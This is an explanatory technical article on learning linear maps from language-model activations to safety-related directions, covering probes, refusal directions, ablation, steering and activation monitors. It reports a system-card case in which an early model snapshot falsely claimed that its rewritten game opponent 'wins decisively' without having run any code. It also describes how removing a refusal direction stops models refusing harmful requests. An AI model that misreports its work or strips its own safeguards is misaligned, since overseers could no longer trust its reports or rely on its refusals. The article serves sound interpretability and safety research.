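# Learned linear maps from model activations to safety subspaces, and how to validate them

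## Activations, affine maps and subspaces

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and uses the last of them to predict the next word. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. Each has thousands of coordinates, none of them labelled with a meaning. People who study or supervise these models often want a few numbers that measure specific properties, such as how harmful a request is, how deceptive an answer is, or how close the model is to refusing. One common way to get them is to fit a matrix and an offset to labelled examples, so that multiplying an activation by the matrix and adding the offset gives one score per property. The calculation is simple, and most of the work is in testing how well the scores measure those properties.

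### How a transformer builds an activation

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts each token off with a vector from a lookup table, its embedding. Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, works on each token separately. Both steps add their output to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as

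```
h′ = h + Attn(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)
```

leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Follow the additions back to the start, and the vector at any layer is the embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer for one token. A 500-token prompt in a 40-layer model yields 20,000 activations, and anyone reading a property from them has to choose which ones to use.

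The residual stream has hundreds of coordinates in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues note that its coordinate axes are arbitrary, because if you rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect any single coordinate to stand for anything. Directions are more likely to be meaningful, since they rotate with the space and the angles between them stay the same. The stream also has limited room for information. At layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues count about 100 times as many neurons (the single units of the MLPs) in the earlier layers as the stream has dimensions, and everything those neurons pass on has to go through the stream.

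### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a matrix to work at all is the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space. How far an activation extends along the direction measures the concept, and adding more of the direction shifts the model's behaviour towards it. The standard example is older than transformers. In the word vectors of a 2013 language model, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so that

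```
vector("queen") ≈ vector("king") + v
```

where v is a single direction for gender. A case nearer to safety is the "truth direction" of Marks and Tegmark, one of the findings that *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reviews: a simple linear probe separates true statements from false ones across a range of topics.

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every concept is a direction, is false, because several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the weak form, that some concepts are directions, is so loose that almost no result could refute it. They argue that a claim of linearity has a definite meaning only for a stated model, layer, definition of the concept and dataset. One of their examples is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied,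 trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black against white discs in its activations reached 62–75% accuracy. On the same boards and model, probes with the discs relabelled as "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99%. A map for "deception" could likewise fail because the model represents a different distinction from the one the labeller used.

Park and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues discuss, split the linear representation hypothesis into three claims: the differences between opposite pairs such as king and queen lie in one shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They showed that the three claims fit together under a suitable way of measuring angles, but only for the last layer. Safety work mostly uses middle layers, where the direction that best measures a concept may not be the one that changes it. *The Linear Representation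 Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation* (2026) also distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them off linearly. Even if both hold, the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons. This makes the linear representation hypothesis more plausible but creates a slight problem for anyone fitting a map. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so if there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, and a score for one concept can pick up a little of others.

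### Maps, subspaces and projections

Take a toy model whose activations have three coordinates, and the activation h = (3, 1, 2).

A *linear map* has the form f(h) = Wh, where W is a matrix and h is the activation. Each row w of W produces one output number, the dot product w·h, which is calculated by multiplying w and h coordinate by coordinate and adding the results.

```
W has rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 2, 0)
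Wh = (3 − 2, 2 × 1) = (1, 2)
```

An *affine map* adds a constant offset, f(h) = Wh + b, which settles what activation counts as zero on each score.

```
b = (−0.5, 1)
Wh + b = (0.5, 3)
```

Here the two outputs would be the concept scores. A realistic map from activations of 4,096 coordinates to five scores has 20,480 numbers in W and five in b.

A *subspace* is the set of all vectors a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … that you can make by scaling a few directions v₁, v₂, … by any numbers a₁, a₂, … and adding the results. This set is called the span of the directions. A safety subspace is the span of a few concept directions.

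```
v₁ = (1, 0, −1) and v₂ = (0, 1, 0)
2v₁ + 3v₂ = (2, 3, −2) is in their span; h = (3, 1, 2) is not
```

These two directions span the same plane as the rows of W, and moving h at right angles to that plane does not change Wh. For example, adding (1, 0, 1) to h leaves Wh at (1, 2). When a map computes five scores from 4,096 coordinates, an activation can move in at least 4,091 dimensions without changing any score.

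The *projection* of h onto a direction v is the part of h that lies along v, and its formula is (h·v / v·v) v.

```
onto v₁: (1/2) × (1, 0, −1) = (0.5, 0, −0.5)
what is left of h: (2.5, 1, 2.5), perpendicular to v₁
```

To project h onto a subspace, we put the subspace's directions into the columns of a matrix V and compute V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀh. If the directions are perpendicular, as v₁ and v₂ are, the result is the sum of the separate projections, (0.5, 1, −0.5). Otherwise, that sum would count the shared part twice, and the factor (VᵀV)⁻¹ corrects for this. Ablation means subtracting the projection from h while the model runs, so that later layers receive only the remainder. Many papers also use "projection" for the score h·v, sometimes after scaling v to length one. This score is a single number, whereas the projection defined above is a vector in activation space.

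A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from activations. Barez and colleagues write a linear probe as ŷ = g(Wh + b), an affine map followed by a fixed function g that puts the result on the right scale. For a yes-or-no property, g is usually the logistic function σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

```
first score from above: 0.5
σ(0.5) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62
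```

With a threshold of 0.5, this probe would flag the activation.

The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates positive from negative examples, without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

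```
positives score 0.9 and 0.4; negatives score 0.5 and 0.1
3 of the 4 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC = 0.75
```

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A map can therefore have an AUROC of 0.99 and still raise far too many alarms at the chosen threshold.

### What a few named scores are for

The most common use is monitoring. A company can catch dangerous requests by having a second language model check every conversation, but that may double the cost. A probe is cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model has already computed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and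 the work informed the probes that now run in Gemini. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A probe can also score each token as the model produces it, as in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which allows a developer to stop a harmful answer before it is complete.

Both groups ended up using nonlinear classifiers instead of a plain affine map. The real-time monitor uses a small recurrent network in place of the linear readout, and Kramár and colleagues pass activations through an MLP and take a maximum over short windows of tokens. A more flexible classifier may well be better if the only goal is to raise an alarm. The case for an affine map is more that researchers can inspect it. Each score is computed with one vector, which they can compare with other vectors, remove from the activations or add to them.

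Auditing is slower than monitoring because investigators read through transcripts and compare what a model wrote with what its activations suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an early snapshot of the model that rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the new version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no way to run code. At those words, a tool that translates activations into English described a fabricated experiment. The tool's free text can express far more than five fixed scores can, but scores are easier to average, plot and compare across many transcripts, and Anthropic had already monitored activations at large scale on transcripts from the reinforcement learning of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

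Steering uses the directions to change behaviour. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts by taking the average activation on stories about one concept and subtracting the average on stories about its opposite. They then scaled a direction to a fraction of the typical activation length and added it at every token of the reply. When they asked Qwen3-8B to argue that it was better than rival models, adding the direction for intellectual honesty made the reply modest about the model's limits, while subtracting it produced a reply that included the claim "I am the ultimate genius."

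The idea has a fairly long history under several names. Probing classifiers spread from about 2015, when researchers began testing whether they could recover parts of speech or sentence length from a layer's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced the linear version in 2016. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues proposed concept activation vectors. They trained a linear classifier to separate activations on examples of a concept from activations on other examples, took the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and measured how much moving activations in that direction changed the network's prediction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) combined reading and controlling representations in language models into one programme and applied it to honesty, power-seeking and other safety concerns. Work on single directions has grown quickly since, and the best-known example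 is the refusal direction of 2024.

### Four questions about a fitted map

Validating a learned map involves checking whether it classifies new cases, what it preserves of the activation, whether another sample would produce the same map, and whether the model uses what the map measures. A map can do well on some of these checks and badly on others. With only eight stories for each side of a pair, Scherbakov and colleagues found directions that separated unseen stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. Yet two such directions from independent sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The cosine rose above 0.9 only with 128 stories per side. Good classification also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because an activation can carry information left over from earlier processing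 that no later layer uses, and a probe may still decode it well.

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating any claim about a model's internals, with recommendations for probes in particular. They line up with the four questions like this:

| Dimension | What it measures | What to check for a probe | Question about the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Agreement between the importance derived from the probe and those effects | Does the model use it? |
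| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for | Coverage of the target concepts or behaviours under different distributions | What does it preserve? |
| Stability | Whether findings survive changes that should not matter | Robustness across random seeds and fitting samples | Would it come out the same again? |
| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Interventions on the probe's directions | Does the model use it? |
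| Human interpretability | Whether people can understand and use the explanation | What the fitting examples share, including confounding factors | Does the name fit? |

The correspondence is loose in places. Classification accuracy on new cases is the test that papers on probes report most often, but it has no row of its own. According to the survey, accuracy alone shows only that a property is decodable, and the survey's closest requirement is coverage under different distributions. The last row adds a question that the other four leave open, which is whether a score measures the property it is named after. The fitting procedure uses only labelled examples, not the score's name. If every deceptive example in the data is also longer than every honest one, a map that measures length will pass for a map that measures deception.

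## Deciding what the subspace should contain

Two papers give different names to vectors computed with the same formula: the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless prompts, scaled to length one. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a study of refusals in different languages, calls this the "harmfulness direction". *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), which uses 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, calls it the "refusal direction". Harm is a property of a request, while refusal is a model's response to it. A map that measures one may measure the other badly, so anyone building a safety subspace has to decide which one each direction should represent.

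Researchers mainly choose directions that separate human-labelled examples, that safety training changed, or that alter the model's behaviour. These methods can give different subspaces even at the same layer of the same model.

### Directions that separate labelled examples

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided harm into 55 kinds, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each kind they trained a linear probe to tell ten harmful prompts from ten safe ones, using the activations at every token. They defined the harmfulness subspace as the span of the 55 probes' weight vectors. They worked mainly with the outputs of the attention modules in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the probes did slightly better than in the residual stream. On held-out data, the probes averaged an accuracy of about 0.90 and an AUROC of about 0.97.

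The span of 55 vectors can have up to 55 dimensions, but it is effectively smaller if the vectors nearly line up. The usual way to check is a singular value decomposition (SVD), which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each one a size, its singular value σ. The squares of the singular values are often called energy. The *effective rank* is the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share τ of the energy:

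```
k = smallest r with (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + … + σₙ²) ≥ τ

singular values 3, 1, 1 have squares 9, 1, 1
τ = 0.80: 9/11 ≈ 0.82, so k = 1
τ = 0.90: 10/11 ≈ 0.91, so k = 2
```

With τ = 0.95, Shah and colleagues found an effective rank of 1 at every layer except the second-to-last. The 55 probes had almost the same direction.

This looks like evidence that the model has one general direction for harm. However, all 55 probes shared the same ten safe prompts, and a shared comparison group can produce a low rank by itself. Suppose three kinds of harm have the following average activations, and each direction is the difference from the safe average:

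```
harmful averages: (10, 1, 0), (10, 0, 1), (10, −1, −1)
safe average: (0, 0, 0)
squared singular values of the three differences: 300, 3, 1
share of the first: 300/304 ≈ 0.99, so k = 1 at τ = 0.95
```

The first coordinate dominates because it separates every harmful group from the safe one. It could represent harm, or equally any other difference between the harmful and safe datasets, such as how the prompts are phrased. Several of Shah and colleagues' other results suggest that the probes did pick up such differences. On harmful and safe prompts from other datasets, mean accuracy fell to 0.65, or 0.60 in the residual stream. The ten highest-scoring words for weapons at one layer and the ten for data theft at another shared nine words, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". The directions also did not cluster by broader category of harm.

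A rank of 1 also doesn't mean that one direction holds all the information. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probes still averaged about 0.87 accuracy and 0.96 AUROC. The activations therefore contained other directions that separated the same examples nearly as well, which the rank doesn't capture because it describes only the fitted weight vectors.

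A subspace defined by labels depends on the labeller's idea of harm and on the choice of safe examples. Its scores are relatively easy to interpret, since anyone can look at the examples to see what "harmful" meant. But the model may not use these directions, because the definition doesn't require it to.

### Directions that safety training changed

A second approach avoids naming the concepts in advance. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, compared the activations of a model before and after extra safety training and asked which directions the training had affected. Write x for an activation before training and T(x) for the activation on the same prompt afterwards. They fitted an affine map that predicts the second from the first with the smallest average squared error:

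```
T(x) ≈ Wx + b
change = T(x) − x ≈ (W − I)x + b
```

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so W − I holds the part of the change that depends on x. Pan and colleagues applied an SVD to W − I and kept the first k right singular vectors. They call the result the *safety residual space* and its first direction the dominant component.

A small example shows what these vectors are. Suppose training adds twice the first coordinate to the third, and also adds 5 to the third coordinate for every prompt:

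```
before: (x₁, x₂, x₃)
after:  (x₁, x₂, x₃ + 2x₁ + 5)

W − I has one nonzero entry, a 2 in row 3, column 1
b = (0, 0, 5)
right singular vector: (1, 0, 0)
left singular vector:  (0, 0, 1)
```

The right singular vector is the direction in the old activation that the change depends on, and the left one is the direction in which the activation moves. Pan and colleagues keep the right one, so their subspace describes what triggers the change more than the direction of the change. The constant 5 ends up in b and does not affect W − I, so this definition would miss the effect of safety training if it shifted every activation by the same amount.

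Pan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and took the activation at the first generated token. Their training set had 1,300 harmful prompts, many of them disguised by known jailbreak methods, and 1,300 harmless ones. They trained one version of the model by supervised fine-tuning, on prompts with target outputs, and another by direct preference optimisation (DPO), on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. With one activation per prompt, 2,600 examples are too few to determine the 4,097 unknowns in each row of the map, so minimising squared error alone does not give a unique W.

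The change had a low effective rank in both versions, but the pattern across layers differed. With supervised fine-tuning, the rank was 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, it kept rising until the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that the answer pairs in DPO lead to more varied outputs. If so, the dimension of a safety subspace defined in this way depends partly on the training method, and the model has no single correct value.

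They then used individual directions as linear classifiers to predict whether the model would refuse. In later layers, the dominant component predicted refusal about as well as the ordinary refusal direction, which they call the probe vector. In earlier layers, the probe vector was more accurate. The best of the first 100 components at each layer came closer to the probe vector's accuracy, even though all the components had a cosine near zero with that vector. Picking the best of 100 somewhat inflates the accuracy, although the best of the components taken directly from the trained model's activations did not predict refusal at all.

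Pan and colleagues conclude that the probe vector combines several safety features. This may well be right, but near-perpendicular directions can also predict the same thing for a simpler reason. How well a direction classifies depends on the gap between the two groups' averages compared with the spread within each group, and the cosine with the difference in means ignores the spread. For example:

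```
difference in means: (10, 0.5)
spread within each group (standard deviation): 5 and 0.1

first coordinate:  gap/spread = 10/5 = 2,    AUROC ≈ 0.92
second coordinate: gap/spread = 0.5/0.1 = 5, AUROC > 0.99
```

The second coordinate is about 87 degrees from the difference in means, yet it separates the groups better. (The AUROC values assume that both coordinates are normally distributed.) So a second predictive direction is evidence that the information is spread over several dimensions, but it does not establish that the model has a second mechanism for refusing.

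Under this definition, the subspace can also include smaller components that respond to how jailbreaks are framed. At layer 14, the dominant component responded mainly to harmful subject matter, but the second responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scene, and the fifth to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play jailbreaks. Few people would label a prompt unsafe because it is fictional. These directions are in the subspace because the training data contained jailbreaks of that kind, and another set of jailbreaks might have produced different directions.

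The definition also leaves out features that the model already has, such as recognition of toxic content, because, as Pan and colleagues point out, training has no reason to change them. Their starting model was an Instruct version that had already gone through safety training, so the safety residual space covers only what one additional round added. It is also somewhat unclear what that round taught, because the main text describes the supervised version as training the model to refuse, while the appendix describes training it to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

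Pan and colleagues offer a theorem to support reading the components as safety features. Under the theorem, if training has converged, every direction in the space must help with the training objective for some pair of inputs. To prove it, they suppose that some direction is useless, note that removing it would leave the objective unchanged, and call this a contradiction. But there is no contradiction, because a model with a useless direction and a model without it can both be optimal. Each component therefore needs its own evidence that it matters for safety, beyond having changed during training.

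### Directions that change behaviour

The third definition is based on the model's behavior. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported finding one direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters. The models stopped refusing harmful requests when they removed this direction from the activations, and refused even harmless requests when they added more of it. They described refusal as a one-dimensional subspace.

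Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, turned this effect into a definition. A refusal direction must have two properties. Adding more of it should steadily raise the probability of refusal, and removing it should stop refusals of harmful requests while leaving answers to harmless ones as they were. By optimising directly for these properties, rather than averaging activations, they found many directions that qualified, and the directions formed cones. An n-dimensional cone consists of every combination

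```
r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0
```

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length one. With two of them the cone is a quarter of a plane, and with three it is one corner of a room.

A cone is smaller than the subspace it spans because it excludes negative coefficients. In five dimensions, the coefficients have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign combinations and the cone allows only one, so it covers 1/32 of the directions in its span. If you build a map onto the whole span of a reported five-dimensional refusal cone, most of the directions you include have never been shown to produce refusal. The opposite of a refusal direction would probably reduce it.

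Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They measured the effect of 256 directions drawn from each cone. As the cones gained dimensions, their weakest directions became much weaker, and this happened faster in small models. They suggest that a larger residual stream has more room for distinct refusal directions, since the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 5,120 coordinates and the 1.5-billion one has 1,536. In the smallest Gemma model, performance clearly dropped after four dimensions. Five is the size of the largest cones this search found, with quality already declining, and does not establish how many dimensions refusal has. Wollschläger and colleagues say that other regions may also control refusal, and that optimising every direction towards the same target responses may have limited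 what they found.

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether perpendicular directions act separately. At a single layer they do, because removing one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged. But later layers are nonlinear and can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. They found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter condition, *representational independence*, which requires that removing either direction leave the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this condition, although each new one had less effect than those before it.

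Behavioural definitions depend on how finely the researcher describes the behaviour. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions, each from a different split of the data. All 11 reliably produced refusals, but the most common type of refusal varied by direction. Some replies refused without giving a reason, while others professed confusion ("I am not sure what you mean"). The directions are interchangeable if the researcher measures only whether the model refused, but when the type of refusal matters, for example because a developer wants the model to explain its refusals, they are different concepts and may need separate scores.

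### Recognising harm and refusing

Most studies of refusal compare harmful prompts with harmless ones, and well-trained models refuse nearly all of the first and few of the second. The two labels then almost coincide, and a difference in means cannot tell them apart. A simple model makes the problem visible. Suppose an activation is some background plus a vector a if the request is harmful, plus a vector c if the model is about to refuse. Let p be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and q the rate on harmless ones. Then

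```
harmful average − harmless average = a + (p − q)c
with p = 0.98 and q = 0.02: a + 0.96c
```

If a and c are perpendicular and have length one, the scores along this direction, leaving out the background, are:

| Request | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | 1.96 |
| Harmful | Answers | 1.00 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0.96 |
| Harmless | Answers | 0 |

The score separates the first row from the last very well, and those two rows make up nearly all of the data. But it barely distinguishes a harmful request the model is about to answer from a harmless one it is about to refuse. The harmful request that gets an answer is the most important case for a monitor. To separate a from c, the data must include these rare combinations. For instance, subtracting answered harmful prompts from refused harmful prompts gives c alone.

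These combinations occur in practice. Models refuse innocent questions that contain alarming words, and they answer harmful questions when jailbroken. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* makes the same distinction for languages with little training data, where models refuse less reliably. According to its title, harm can still be decoded from the activations in these languages, but the model fails to turn that information into a refusal.

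In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) estimated one axis for recognising harm and another for refusing in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In early layers the two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers the cosine approached that of random pairs of vectors. The deep-layer result is more convincing, because the method could produce a negative cosine even if the two processes were unrelated. Wu and colleagues compute the refusal axis by subtracting one harmful-minus-harmless difference from another, and the subtracted difference is also the basis of the recognition axis.

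*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares refusal with moral judgement more broadly. It studies OLMo-3, whose developer publishes checkpoints from throughout training. A three-dimensional subspace that separates moral from neutral text formed during pretraining, before any safety training. By the end of pretraining it was almost identical to its final form (cosine 0.999), and later fine-tuning rotated it once by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model. That is about twice the 95th percentile for comparable random directions (0.070), so a weak precursor existed, but post-training built most of the refusal direction. This fits Pan and colleagues' warning about what their method leaves out, because a subspace defined by what safety training changed will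 tend to contain refusal and may miss much of the recognition of harm that formed earlier.

At the last token before the answer, the refusal direction in OLMo-3 had a cosine of 0.10 with a direction distinguishing moral approval from disapproval. This is within chance, because nearly all the variation at this token lies in about 15 dimensions, where unrelated directions can easily have cosines up to 0.41. The same value would be well above chance if the variation were spread evenly across all 4,096 dimensions. It is safer to conclude that the measurement found no link between the two directions than that they are actively separated, as Reblitz-Richardson claims, since more than a quarter of random pairs in 15 dimensions have a cosine of 0.10 or less in absolute value. The result was similarly clear in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 7B the cosine was 0.32 against a chance level of 0.42, so a link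 is harder to rule out there.

Separate axes can still be causally connected. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping the whole moral subspace, while the effect on moral judgement grew with the size of the swapped part. Refusal in this model seems to depend on harm and little else in the moral subspace, and about three-quarters of what drives it lies outside that subspace. In a less thorough comparison, refusal in Llama appeared to depend on moral content more broadly, so a map that works for one model family may leave out relevant directions in another.

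### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

So far, a safety subspace has meant a span of directions related to safety. Some methods also assume that the subspace contains little else. They project a model's updates onto the subspace, or away from it, to protect safety during later training, which works only if the assumption holds. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four experiments concern weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the fourth concerns activations.

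In one study, researchers defined a candidate safety subspace as the top singular directions of the weight change between a base model and its aligned version. They repeated the tests with base models that they had fine-tuned on safe answers. They then trained the aligned model further, once on maths problems and once on harmful answers, and projected each update onto this subspace. Both updates kept about the same share of their energy, and so did projections onto random subspaces of equal size. The top directions affected behaviour more than random ones, but this held for both kinds of training. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping the top quarter of directions gave a maths accuracy of 0.53, compared with 0.50 for random directions. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.80 for the top directions and about 1.65 for random ones.

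Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, but their results for Llama 2 7B are less even. Full training raised that model's maths accuracy from 0.20 to 0.30 and its harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.41. With a quarter of the directions, the top ones gave accuracy 0.01 higher than random ones, a tenth of the full gain, and harmfulness 0.43 higher, about a quarter of the full rise. The candidate subspace is not exclusive to safety in any of the models, but in this one it seems somewhat more relevant to harm than to maths.

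The second experiment mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data and then removed the candidate subspace from the resulting update. Harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together, whereas removing a subspace specific to safety should have reduced harmfulness and preserved maths accuracy. Removing the top directions reduced accuracy more than removing random ones did, and reduced harmfulness at a similar rate.

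For the third experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues dropped the candidate subspace and compared the updates with each other. For each update they kept the fewest top singular directions that held a chosen share of the energy, put these into the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂, and computed the *mode subspace overlap* (MSO):

```
MSO = (sum of squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / min(k₁, k₂)
expected value for random subspaces = max(k₁, k₂) / d

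example: k₁ = 50, k₂ = 200, d = 4,096
random baseline = 200/4,096 ≈ 0.05
```

Here k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions kept and d is the dimension of the space. The MSO is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one of them contains the other. (It is the average squared cosine of their principal angles.)

If safety had its own region of weight space, the alignment and harmful updates should share it, since one builds safety up and the other breaks it down. All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would. But the alignment and harmful updates did not have the largest overlap at any layer of any model, and the harmful and maths updates overlapped most. In the models fine-tuned on safe answers, the largest overlap was between the safety and maths updates. Ponkshe and colleagues report that their findings on weights also held in a Llama model they safety-tuned with DPO. Part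 of the overlap between the harmful and maths updates may come from both starting from the aligned model, but this would not explain the result for the safety update.

The fourth experiment is the most relevant to maps from activations. Ponkshe and colleagues ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through the models, collected the activation at the last generated token, and computed the MSO between the sets. The harmful and maths sets overlapped well above the random baseline, and in some models they overlapped more than the two harmful sets did with each other. The results were similar with earlier tokens and with a different set of harmless prompts. They found no sign of a region that only harmful prompts activate, and they conclude that "safety alignment is not linearly separable in LLMs."

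This seems to contradict a good deal of work in which a linear classifier separates safe from unsafe inputs. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports this separation in eight small language models (four text generators and four text encoders), using only 500 labelled training examples per domain. F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe prompts caught, was above 0.90 out of 1 for finance, regulation and law, and in the low to mid 0.70s for subtle hate speech. The method also covered 16 languages other than English.

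The two sets of results are compatible, because they measure different things. Consider activations with three coordinates:

```
harmful prompts:  x₁ and x₂ vary widely (mean square 100 each), x₃ = +0.5
harmless prompts: x₁ and x₂ vary just as widely,                x₃ = −0.5

directions holding 95% of the energy: x₁ and x₂ in both groups, so MSO = 1
classifier "harmful if x₃ > 0": always correct
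```

The MSO is 1, yet a linear classifier separates the two groups perfectly. The MSO keeps only the directions with the most energy, so it leaves out x₃, which has almost none. It would still be 1 if it included all three directions, because both groups span the whole space and differ only in where they lie within it. A linear classifier can use any direction in which the gap between the groups is large relative to the spread within them. Ermellino and colleagues find their directions with linear discriminant analysis, which explicitly favours a small spread within each group.

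Real models can resemble this example. Reblitz-Richardson ranked directions by how much the activations vary along them, and the refusal directions in OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B were in the lowest tenth. An overlap measure restricted to high-energy directions would probably miss both. The activation experiment therefore shows that harmful and harmless prompts mostly use the same high-energy directions, as expected for English text going through the same model, but it gives little information about whether a lower-energy direction separates them.

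The classifiers cannot establish that safety has a subspace of its own. In the toy example, x₃ might also vary with a prompt's topic or language in data nobody has looked at, and the classifier would be just as accurate on the original two groups. Ermellino and colleagues fit a new direction for each domain and each language, because they expect "safe" and "unsafe" to mean different things in each. Their results support the "single direction" in their title only within each setting, so a monitor for several settings may need several directions.

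Ponkshe and colleagues state their claim more narrowly in an appendix than in their conclusion. They accept that researchers can reliably find directions that strongly affect refusal in a given model on given prompts. They reject the idea of a small, stable subspace that encodes only safety, survives further training, and can be edited without loss of other abilities. Their weight experiments are fairly strong evidence against the particular subspaces that existing defences use, but do not rule out every safety subspace, because all of the candidates came from the largest directions of an update. The work on refusal also suggests that directions differ in how exclusively they affect safety. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed the ordinary difference-in-means direction from Gemma 2 9B, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 61.1 to 52.8. It fell only to 56.7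 when they instead removed a direction they had optimised to spare harmless behaviour.

How much unrelated information the subspace can contain depends on its use. A monitor only has to separate the cases it will be used on, so its directions can also carry other information as long as that doesn't cause errors. Labels are the natural starting point for a monitor, with harm and refusal labelled separately. A subspace meant to show what a round of safety training did should come from the change in activations, even if some of its directions are hard to name. Removing a subspace or protecting it during training is much more demanding, because anything else in the subspace is removed or protected too. Directions for these uses should be chosen by their effects on behaviour, and their effects on unrelated abilities should be checked as carefully as their effects on safety.

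## Collecting labelled activations

To collect data for a map, you run labelled texts through the model and save an activation and a label for each. The fitting procedure uses only these pairs, so much of the work is making sure that the two groups of texts don't differ in ways other than the labelled property.

### The property and its opposite

The name of a concept does not fix a direction, because a difference in means also depends on what you subtract. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, one for pleasantness and one for arousal:

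```
calm = (1, −1)   anxious = (−1, 1)   bored = (−1, −1)   excited = (1, 1)

calm − anxious = (2, −2)
calm − bored   = (2, 0)
calm − excited = (0, −2)
```

All three are directions for calm, but "calm minus bored" measures only pleasantness and "calm minus excited" measures only low arousal. These two directions are at right angles.

For this reason, Scherbakov and colleagues use pairs of opposites as the unit rather than single concepts. They contrast this with earlier work by Sofroniew and colleagues, who subtracted the average of all other emotions from each emotion. Most of the others are negative, so the vector for calm largely reflects the difference between pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and its meaning shifts whenever the list of emotions changes.

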